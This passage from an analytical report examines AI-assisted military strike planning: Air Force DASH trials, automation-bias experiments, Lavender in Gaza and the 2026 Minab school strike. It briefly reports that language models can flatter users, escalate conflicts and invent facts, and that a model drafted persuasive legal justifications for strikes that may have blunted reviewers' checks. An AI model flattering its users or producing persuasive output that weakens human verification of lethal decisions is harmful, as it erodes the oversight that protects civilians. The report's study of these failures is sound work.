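It is also unclear how the Air Force arrived at the percentages, because the official account of DASH-3 leaves out who scored the plans, how many they scored, and whether they knew which ones came from software. If people wrote 25 plans and 12 passed, the score would be 48%, but with so small a sample their true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 67%. Evaluators who knew which plans came from software might also have scored those plans more generously or more harshly.

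The Air Force is reporting on its own project. The team that runs the trials also promotes the Transformational Model, and the results are meant to guide what the service buys. These interests are a reason to want to see the data and scoring rules, though they don't make the results false. Ohlund himself gave most of the caveats about the 97% figure.

### The 2026 trials

MASH, held in May 2026, is more relevant to whole plans because it connected the three steps. Six companies and a military team supplied the software, and members of the Space Force joined the battle managers. In each simulation, three programs from different companies worked in sequence, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed the data between them. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the last program took each pairing of a weapon with its intended effect, added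 the support it needed, then moved to the next pairing in the ranking.

A program of this kind can produce a small strike plan, such as an attack on a radar followed by a bomber's attack on the target behind it. But it works through the main attacks one at a time. As described, it has no step to check whether one main attack makes another unnecessary or more valuable, so it could miss a pair like nodes B and C in the supply network.

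Errors can also accumulate when the steps are connected. If one tool matches weapons correctly 70% of the time, and a second tool builds viable plans from those matches 97% of the time, about 68% of the results will be sound (0.70 × 0.97), unless the second tool or a person rejects bad matches. These figures come from different trials, so the calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why a high score on the last step is weak evidence that the whole sequence works.

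The only number from MASH comes from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager. He estimated that with the software his team could do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. By then the team also had another week of practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled the earlier successes, but he gave no viability figure. The participants also had to evaluate the software's reasoning with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement helps developers improve a tool but is a poor way to get an independent score.

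The U.S. Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which the Air Force published in September, lists the tasks as recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. It also reports that the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios, and that software measured the crews' performance with and without the companies' tools. Changing the rules is a good way to test whether a program notices that an earlier plan is no longer allowed. The article doesn't report how the programs did.

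Ohlund said the trial focused on game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does, and that future trials will too. He wants problems with no perfect answer, where people must weigh trade-offs. Such problems are closer to war than a fuel calculation is, but they are harder to score because competent officers may disagree about which plan is better.

### Academic tests of language models

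Researchers outside the DASH series have tested language models on similar work, mostly in games and simulations. An early paper, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), gave a language model excerpts from military doctrine and had it plan battles in a militarised version of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. It compared the model's plans with those of a human expert and of programs trained by reinforcement learning. The model could also revise a plan in response to a commander's comments. The system ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

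Later systems divide the work among several programs. *IFPV* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that turns a commander's intent into a sequence of actions, and a simulation with an active enemy that tests the plan. *IFPV* reports 19.4% better mission success and 41.7% lower cost than when a language model writes the plan in a single step. If the single-step method succeeded half the time, the new one would succeed about 60% of the time, or 69% if the reported gain is in percentage points. These results compare two machine methods, so they don't show how either would do against a human staff. Testing a plan against a simulated enemy is better than relying on a written assessment, provided that the simulated enemy behaves like a real one.

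*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) applies game theory to the enemy's choices, as the Air Force did in July. Park and colleagues cite experiments in which language models played opposing national leaders in a simulated crisis. The models were able to respond to each other and weigh the risk of escalation. A model could be good at this but bad at scheduling tankers and jammers, or the reverse.

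Researchers are also building standard tests, such as *MA-Bench* (2026), which measures operational planning by language models. *WARBENCH* (2026) criticizes existing evaluations for relying mainly on tactical success and neglecting the legal and ethical limits on what a model may propose. It warns that a program rewarded only for enemy casualties or captured territory may repeat the old mistake of treating attrition as victory.

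## Experiments on people who check machine advice

The DASH results provide a good deal of evidence about the plans but little about whether a reviewer would notice a bad one. Researchers have studied how well people notice bad advice on much simpler problems, usually by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer would make an error of commission by approving the infrared weapon that DASH-2 software proposed for a cloudy day, and an error of omission by approving a strike on a power station because no warning appeared about the hospital on the same power line.

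Errors of commission are fairly easy to measure. A person gives an answer, sees the machine's advice and may change the answer, and the researchers know which answer was right. To measure errors of omission, researchers need a fault that the machine does not flag and a way for people to report it unprompted. The main experiments below measure only errors of commission, although many of the likely faults in a strike plan are things the software left out.

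A study also has to count how often people reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion, because someone who rejects all advice will never follow bad advice but is no use as a reviewer.

### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had about 9,000 adults in nine countries judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and its source was described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

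People changed their answers 23% of the time. The advice was random, so it contradicted about half of all first answers. If people rarely changed an answer the adviser agreed with, they changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements. Some of those changes corrected mistakes, so this share is not an error rate.

The estimated chance of switching answers on an AI's advice was highest, at 25%, for people with a middling background in AI. It was 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. The 16% figure is based on few people, since only 25 in the whole sample answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. More background also seemed to improve the quality of the switches. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rather than created one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background increased.

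Other effects were small. A claim of extensive testing raised switching by less than two percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by three or four. The harder rounds allowed less time, hid more of the aircraft, and always came last, so the experiment cannot show the effect of time pressure alone.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe repeating the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could find the answer by looking carefully at the picture. When the AI's advice in those rounds was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as sex and practice scores.

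This is encouraging, but it rests on 20 such errors by cadets. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference but accept that they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the civilians answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often in this experiment, so the label was no guide to whether the advice was right.

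Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The figure probably overstates aversion to the advice. For the cadets, it is a share of 516 rounds, nearly all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 is about 524), so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and kept that answer.

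### When people cannot check the answer

People deferred to the machine far more often in a task that gave them no way to check its advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had unlimited time to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

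When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people). Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% after a disagreement in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. The robot's humanlike manner explains little of this effect, because a plain machine that gave its verdicts as text still changed people's minds in 65.1% of cases.

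The cadets could compare the picture with a guide, but these participants had only a fading memory, and they rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. A commander who receives a finished plan may be more like these participants. The commander cannot re-examine every image or redo the scheduling, and the fullest account of why the plan should work comes from the software that made it. However, Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedure, and they call for tests with people with relevant expertise.

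All three experiments made people decide before they saw the advice, a safeguard that reformers often recommend. People still abandoned correct answers, but none of the experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the safeguard helped. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think reduced overtrust.

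Deciding before seeing the machine's advice is also harder when that advice is a plan. A commander can form a view of one aircraft in ten seconds but cannot draft a day's air attacks before looking at the machine's version. A more practical rule might be for commanders to write down beforehand which steps must come before others and what would justify calling off the attack, then compare those notes with the plan.

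*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people followed noticeably wrong AI advice on a classification task and kept making the same errors after the researchers removed the AI. Staff who plan with one tool for months could likewise pick up its blind spots and repeat them even in notes they write without it.

Most evidence from serving officers is about their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, and when people kept some control over it. These sensible conditions are evidence against the idea that officers believe in deferring to machines, but they don't show how often the officers would catch an error at the end of a long shift.

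### Explanations and confidence scores

Software can give a reviewer more information. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions. For each mission, they had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send. The software recommended one vehicle as Plan A and was right 75% of the time.

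In half the missions, students saw only how the software weighted the three factors. In the other half, they also saw how it had made its calculations and what it expected each plan to achieve. The fuller explanation made them better at telling good advice from bad, sped up their correct decisions, and lowered the workload they reported.

Some students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which brought no overall gain. When it was less confident, they rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice, and took longer. This could still be worthwhile for strikes. If a warning led reviewers to stop five more bad attacks and five more sound ones, their accuracy would not change, but many commanders would accept that exchange. But reviewers might reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that is right. Tatasciore and colleagues describe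 an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which those who saw the system's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias but commonly used this strategy.

Explanations have also had mixed results. In two earlier studies from the same research group, explanations made people generally more willing to agree with the software, and most of the benefit came from people accepting more good advice. In another study, explanations made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

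The software's reliability seems to affect how well people catch its errors. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* tested explanations from more and less reliable software. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary of the results, fuller explanations helped people reject the errors of the less reliable software, but not the rarer errors of the more reliable software. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review that similarly found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

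Better software can still be safer overall, even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one program is wrong in 30% of cases and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 9% of its output is both wrong and approved. A better program is wrong in 3% of cases, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20% of the errors, so 2.4% of its output is both wrong and approved. But the reviewers now contribute very little, and if the program's error rate rises in unfamiliar conditions, they will let most of the new errors through.

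Machine advice often improves human decisions. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people chose vehicles faster and more accurately with recommendations than without. Lushenko, however, cites research in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. These findings are compatible because a person may decide better with good software and still overrule it when it is right.

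### Patriot and Aegis

The best-known military cases date from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. Breaking Defense reports 11 Patriot launches, so nearly one in five hit an allied aircraft.

Patriot has one mode in which it fires by itself unless someone stops it, and a second in which it identifies and ranks threats but leaves the decision to fire to a person. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in the second mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 war encouraged crews to trust it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained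 crew is in effect fully automatic.

Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on the software. It argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction, which it traces to a gap between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its programs. The two accounts are compatible, because the software produced the false identification and the crew had the last chance to catch it. A Pentagon advisory board that reviewed the cases in 2005 also found a series of human and machine failures.

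The US Navy's Aegis system has similar automatic modes, but the Navy trains its crews to rely on their own judgement. Several sailors help identify each track, and a 1991 manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported that the plane was a military aircraft and was descending, although Aegis had correctly identified it as civilian and climbing.

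In these cases, trained people made both errors while under stress and with very little time. The cases do not show which policy is safer, because the missions, crews and years all differed.

### How far the findings apply to strike plans

| Study | Reviewers | Time to judge | Share of advice that was wrong | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | 7 or 10 seconds | Half | One aircraft |
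| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young civilians | 7 or 10 seconds | Half | One aircraft |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 civilians | No limit, after a brief view | Half | One image |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 131 students | A countdown on screen | A quarter | Which of two vehicles to send |

The participants in these experiments made decisions that could not kill anyone, and none of them had years of experience in targeting. Real stakes might make officers more careful, but fatigue and pressure from superiors could make them less careful. Officers also work in teams and can consult lawyers and analysts, whereas each participant worked alone.

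The advice was also wrong far more often than a headquarters would tolerate. If reviewers become less careful as software improves, the experiments may underestimate the share of a good program's rare errors that reviewers would miss. Participants always chose between two answers, so the results do not show what happens when software offers ten options, or the roughly 300 per problem that some DASH-2 tools produced.

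The largest gap is that each judgement was independent. A mistake about one aircraft did not change the right answer for the next, whereas a mistake in a plan would affect later steps. Two papers come somewhat closer to testing the review of a plan. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of earlier studies, reports some evidence that fuller explanations shortened the time people needed to check planning proposals in a mission with helicopters and drones. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses a game in which AI advisers recommend an action at every decision point and players later say when they think each adviser was wrong. This tests whether people can trace a bad result to its cause, but the players still approve one move at a time.

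### What an experiment on whole plans would measure

A direct test would give experienced officers plans of perhaps a dozen linked strikes. Some plans would be sound, and others would each contain one fault that independent experts had confirmed beforehand. Some of the faulty plans would have a wrong target, which a reviewer could find by checking entries one at a time. In the rest, every target would be genuine and lawful, but the bombers would arrive before anyone had disabled the radar, or two strikes would rely on the same doubtful report, or the civilian estimate would be out of date by the time of the attack.

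The researchers would count how many faults of each kind the officers found and how many sound plans they rejected. They would also need to examine the repairs, since an officer who correctly deletes one strike may leave another without the support it needs. Running each corrected plan through a simulation would show whether the review had improved it. To measure errors of omission, the researchers could make the first step fail after approval, without any alert, and record which officers withdrew their approval for the second.

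Different groups would have five minutes, twenty minutes or an hour to review the plan. One group would write down its own constraints before seeing it. Commanders already miss errors in their staff's work, so another group would need to review human-made plans with the same faults to show whether machine-made plans are harder to check.

Such an experiment takes many hours when faults are rare. Researchers would need about 80 reviews of faulty plans per group to distinguish reliably between officers who catch 60% of faults and officers who catch 80%. If only 3% of plans were faulty, as with the best tool in DASH-3, each group would have to do about 2,700 reviews, which would take nearly 900 hours at twenty minutes each. Researchers could plant faults more often, but officers would then expect them and probably catch a larger share than they would in a war.

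None of the experiments described here does all this, though an armed force may have run one that does without publishing it. The DASH trials already include battle managers, planning software, simulated combat and people who score the plans. To do all this, they would also need planted faults and reviewers who had not spent the week helping the developers improve the tool.

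## Reports of human review in Gaza and Iran

Nobody has published an experiment on human review of whole plans, so the nearest evidence of how officers treat machine output under real pressure comes from two wars. Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists how they checked the people that software proposed as targets in Gaza. American officials, mostly speaking anonymously, have explained how a missile hit a school in Iran on the first day of the 2026 campaign. The reviewers in both wars had training and real responsibility, unlike most of the volunteers in the experiments. But nobody knows how many of the targets they saw were wrong, so nobody can calculate what share of the errors they caught.

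### Habsora and Lavender

Habsora, or "the Gospel", proposes buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender proposes people. The American news site Common Dreams reports that Habsora can generate dozens of targets in a day. Most of what outsiders know about how officers used the two programs comes from investigations by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication, Local Call.

The first investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared in 2023 and drew on accounts from current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The reporters concluded that three changes had probably contributed to the destruction early in the war. The army had more freedom to bomb non-military targets, had relaxed its limits on expected civilian casualties, and was using AI to generate more targets than ever before.

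In April 2024 the magazine published a second investigation, by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six intelligence officers with first-hand experience of such programs in the war. Longreads (2024) reprints a central passage, which reports that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the program had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. The army gave this approval despite knowing that Lavender made what it regarded as errors in about 10% of cases, and that the program sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

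The 20 seconds is one officer's estimate of his or her own habit, so it may not be typical of the whole army or of the later war. The kind of check matters more than its length. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 95 of those 100 are men. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex will catch five of the 100 errors, which lowers the share of wrong names from 10% to about 9.5%. Spending five minutes on the same check would not lower it further.

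The 10% figure is also imprecise, because it depends on whether men with loose connections to Hamas were counted as errors. A broader definition of a militant would have lowered the rate for the same list of names. In *Israel’s lethal AI*, Nover cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 people whom Lavender identified as potential targets. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of them were errors. Not all of them were necessarily attacked, so this is not a count of people killed by mistake.

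The Israeli military disputes this description of the review. According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. Nover points out that the military's statement did not deny that Lavender exists. The two sides could both be right about the facts, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision, and the program has formally given advice. They disagree about whether the officer did enough to judge that advice, and a general statement that humans decide is no evidence on this point. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected would be much better evidence.

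The six officers are fairly good witnesses. They described their own work, and some of what they said reflects badly on them. People seldom invent such things about themselves. But readers cannot identify the officers, and no single officer could have seen how the whole army used the program.

The later coverage adds little to their testimony. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 shared its accounts with the Guardian, and the articles by Fortune, Common Dreams and Nover all draw on the same investigation, so they don't independently confirm it. Bloomberg is a separate source. It reported in July 2023, before the war, that the Israeli military used a program to recommend targets. The evidence that such software exists and is in use is therefore strong. The evidence that officers barely checked its output is only moderate, and only one person reported the 20-second check.

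### What commanders decided

Both investigations describe both recommendations from software and permissions from commanders, which can have very different effects. Suppose a program lists ten men, and analysts expect attacks on their homes to kill 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 15 and 20 civilians respectively. If commanders allow up to two expected civilian deaths per attack, officers may attack four of the men, with three expected civilian deaths in total. If commanders raise the limit to 15 while the program and its list stay the same, officers may attack nine of the men, with 46 expected civilian deaths in total.

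Commanders also decide how strong the evidence against a person has to be and how much checking each name needs. According to the officers, the army itself decided to accept Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. A better program would have put fewer wrong names on the lists, but it would not have restored the review of that intelligence.

The software still matters, because its effect multiplies that of the limit. If the program lists ten times as many similar men, the expected total rises from three to 30 under the strict limit and from 46 to 460 under the loose one. The 2023 investigation describes both changes happening together, so it cannot show how much of the destruction each caused.

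Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, argues that pointing to policy choices about targets and civilian casualties shifts responsibility away from the people who design and use AI. A reviewer in Inside Story, an Australian magazine, disagrees, because the settings on such systems also result from the choices of designers and users. The reviewer seems right about where settings come from. But Manson's concern is reasonable where an officer sees only a list of names and can't question the cut-off that put them there because it isn't shown.

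### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. In April, Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that U.S. Central Command was claiming to have hit about 12,000 targets. That is roughly 300 a day over some 40 days, so the first day was far busier than average.

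It is unclear how many of these targets the software proposed. Military Times reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, the language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". She has also said that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had any language models, so a first-day total of that size doesn't show that Claude increased the number of targets.

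Central Command has said that AI reduced some tasks from days or hours to as little as seconds. This is an admission that the headquarters relied on the software, but it refers to processes in general. Finding an old photograph in seconds is useful and carries little risk, but deciding in seconds whether it is still accurate would be alarming.

Staff can also do much of the work on planned targets, including choosing weapons, before a war starts. They keep the files in a target bank for commanders to use when fighting begins. Central Command reviewed targets before the Iran operation, according to The Decoder, and the file on the school that American forces hit was years old. So many of the first day's targets probably came from a target bank, with weapons already matched.

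For this reason, an investigator cannot tell from the number of strikes in a day how long anyone spent reviewing each target. An officer may have studied a target for an hour the previous autumn, or nobody may have looked at it properly since 2019. If a target came from a target bank, an investigator would learn more from the date of its last real check than from the number of strikes that day.

A target bank can also make old information look more reliable than it is. A file that lists coordinates, a suitable weapon and a fuse setting looks finished, but whoever added those details assumed the target had been identified correctly. For example, a weaponeer can pick the right bomb for a naval building without checking whether the building still belongs to a navy.

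The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. His statement covers timing as well as targets, but it leaves open whether anyone considered the order of the attacks as a whole or approved a time for each attack separately. It is strong evidence of the official rule but only weak evidence of how carefully people applied it.

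### From distrust to "accept, accept, accept"

Cooper's statement does not rule out reviews like those of the artillery targeter Manson described, who at first distrusted the software but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". Manson told GZERO Media that anyone who relies on AI is "also relying on it to make mistakes". According to her, the American military knows that language models can flatter their users, escalate conflicts and invent facts, but does not yet have adequate fixes.

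Maven's early history shows how such a change of attitude can happen. Manson told Hendrix about the project's first trial in Somalia, where software marked objects in drone video. It assessed each frame separately, so the boxes it drew flickered as it found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. It also marked far too much, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The project then sent someone who understood their work to sit with them and adjust the display, and eventually the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. Even some of the project's sceptical supporters began to change their minds, though Manson adds that the software remained poor for years.

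One success like this is a good reason to let software search the video, but a much weaker reason to accept its labels unchecked, because a program can notice things that people miss and still misidentify them. The analysts in Somalia could look at the bushes themselves, but the artillery targeter often had no comparable way to check.

Manson's book is probably the best source on how Maven developed. A reviewer for Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, found it hard to imagine how she had obtained so much information. Some of it came from Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, who spoke to her every Friday for a year. This access makes the book a reliable source on what the builders wanted and did, but a book based on interviews cannot supply error rates. The artillery targeter's story is about a stream of possible targets, so it is not evidence of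 how officers treat a planned sequence of strikes.

### The school in Minab

American missiles struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab during lessons on the first morning of the war. The school was fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an interview from the American broadcaster NPR, describes an investigation by Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and firefighters. A preschool teacher nearby told her pupils to get under their desks when the first explosion shattered the windows. More explosions followed. She led the five- and six-year-olds outside, saw the school in flames and told them not to look back.

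Sources give different death tolls. Drop Site counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Bloomberg reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. In March, Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 adults.

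The number 168 appears in one place as the total killed and in another as the number of children killed, so somebody may have confused the two. That would explain part of the gap, but not why Drop Site counts more teachers than state media count adults. Firefighters described bodies in pieces, which must have made counting difficult. Drop Site's figure is the most useful because its reporters worked from interviews with people who were there. In every count, most of the dead were children. Interviews with survivors are far better evidence of what happened in the school than of why American officers chose to strike it.

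President Trump at first suggested, without evidence, that Iran had carried out the attack. By 11 March, American officials were telling reporters that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. An official told Associated Press (2026) in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, the independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, says that the full report has been nearly complete for several months. It also says that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intend to withhold the report until after the November 2026 elections at the earliest. The Pentagon says that the investigation is continuing.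 Until it publishes the report, the public explanation of the strike depends mainly on unnamed officials.

### How the error survived

Satellite images independently confirm one part of that explanation, that the school building was once inside the IRGC compound. Amnesty International found that a wall between them appeared between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and identifies an outdoor play area on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a website and used social media, but the American database still listed the site as a military facility.

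In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Others later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The Decoder, which takes these details from the Los Angeles Times, reports that the database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

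The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there. Anyone who compared even these old images with the label would then have had reason to doubt it. Newer images alone might not have saved the school, because a reviewer who trusts the label has no reason to look for a playground.

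The procedure included further checks that could have caught the mistake. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report in the Oman Observer, says that officers are supposed to check old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency against material from the agency that analyses satellite imagery. It adds that the Defense Intelligence Agency had long paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy. An old entry on a minor naval site was therefore unlikely to be updated before a war made the site important.

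The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports the most serious allegation about the final review. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". If this is true, the reviewers had reason to doubt the target, and more time would have helped only if they had used it to act on the warnings.

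Vetting by the wider intelligence community might also have caught the mistake. The Decoder describes this vetting as optional and reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign, but the official was describing good practice and did not claim to know about this case.

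A reviewer in Inside Story suggested that the targeting process may have worked as intended, with the United States accepting a high risk to civilians to hit an important target. The reviewer also suggested that the databases might have been out of date, which fits the later accounts better. If officers believed the building was a naval facility, they probably never weighed the risk to the children inside it. In that case, a stricter limit on expected civilian deaths would not have protected the school, because the estimate would have left the children out.

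### Whether AI contributed to the strike

Central Command used Maven during the campaign, and Manson's reporting supports the claim that it also used Claude. Nothing published so far shows that either system chose the school. The New York Times reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets, and The New Indian Express found that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The school building was fully separated from the compound by about 2016, a year before Project Maven began, so the software did not create the original mistake.

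A more plausible claim is that people trusted Maven to catch the mistake. Bloomberg reports that Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, which credits the Washington Post, adds that Central Command staff apparently expected Maven to identify stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

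These statements are compatible. If staff expected the software to find stale entries and the company never agreed to provide that check, each could have assumed that someone else was responsible for it. This would be an error of omission in the sense used in the experiments, since officers took the absence of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong.

CNN's sources say instead that warnings appeared and people ignored them. The two accounts could both be accurate if the warnings appeared in one program while Maven displayed the same target without them. If no warning reached the reviewers, engineers need to connect the databases to prevent a repeat. If reviewers saw warnings and dismissed them, a better connection would give them more warnings to dismiss, and it would help more to block an attack until a named person had answered the warning.

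Others have blamed people and not AI. Former military officials told Semafor in March that people had supplied Maven with stale data. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the attack was "almost definitely" a strike on given coordinates. Matviyuk had no inside knowledge, and the former officials spoke before the reports of over-reliance appeared. Stale data would explain the wrong label but not the failure to notice it, and deciding to let software do the checking is also a human decision.

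The evidence for the data failure is fairly strong, because officials described it to several news organisations and satellite images confirm that the site had changed. The evidence on AI is weaker, because it comes from second-hand accounts of an unpublished report, and "over-reliance" could mean anything from trusting a map to skipping a check. These accounts may also be less independent than they seem. The Decoder credits its details to the Los Angeles Times but reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency answered questions from Bloomberg, so the newspaper probably republished a Bloomberg story.

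### Kevin Baker's objection

On 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Much of the public discussion was about whether Claude had picked it. Kevin T. Baker argues that this question distracts from the real problem. In his view, summarised by Longreads (2026), people in the American military decided over many years to shorten the steps between finding something and destroying it so that they could take human decisions out of the process, and this left room for errors like the one in Minab.

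Baker points out that the target file for the school described it as a military facility. He draws on Lucy Suchman's 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, which shows how formal procedures hide the work that produces their results. A plan looks complete afterwards partly because of what it leaves out. The file left out the analyst's 2019 note, and a commander reading the file would have had no sign that anything was missing.

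Most of the later findings support Baker. The unlinked databases, the late replacement and the optional vetting are all organisational features that don't depend on a language model. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise responded to the March findings by calling for reform within the American military. Manson's history also supports Baker's account of how the procedure changed. She told Hendrix that Cukor wanted to go around the intelligence staff and deliver AI straight to operations, and that Maven is the result. This puts intelligence in front of the people who order attacks, but it may leave them further from the analysts who know which entries are doubtful.

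However, speed explains less than Baker's argument suggests. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade followed three meetings at the CIA and had much the same cause, an old location in several databases. A slower campaign might have given officers time for a final check in Minab, but the military had not corrected the entry in the nearly seven years between the analyst's note and the attack.

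Language models can affect a review without choosing any targets, though Baker is right that the question about Claude is too narrow. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A well-written justification for attacking a naval facility could make a reviewer less likely to ask whether the site was in fact a naval facility. The lawmakers also asked whether a human had verified the target, which is close to the question Baker wanted people to ask.

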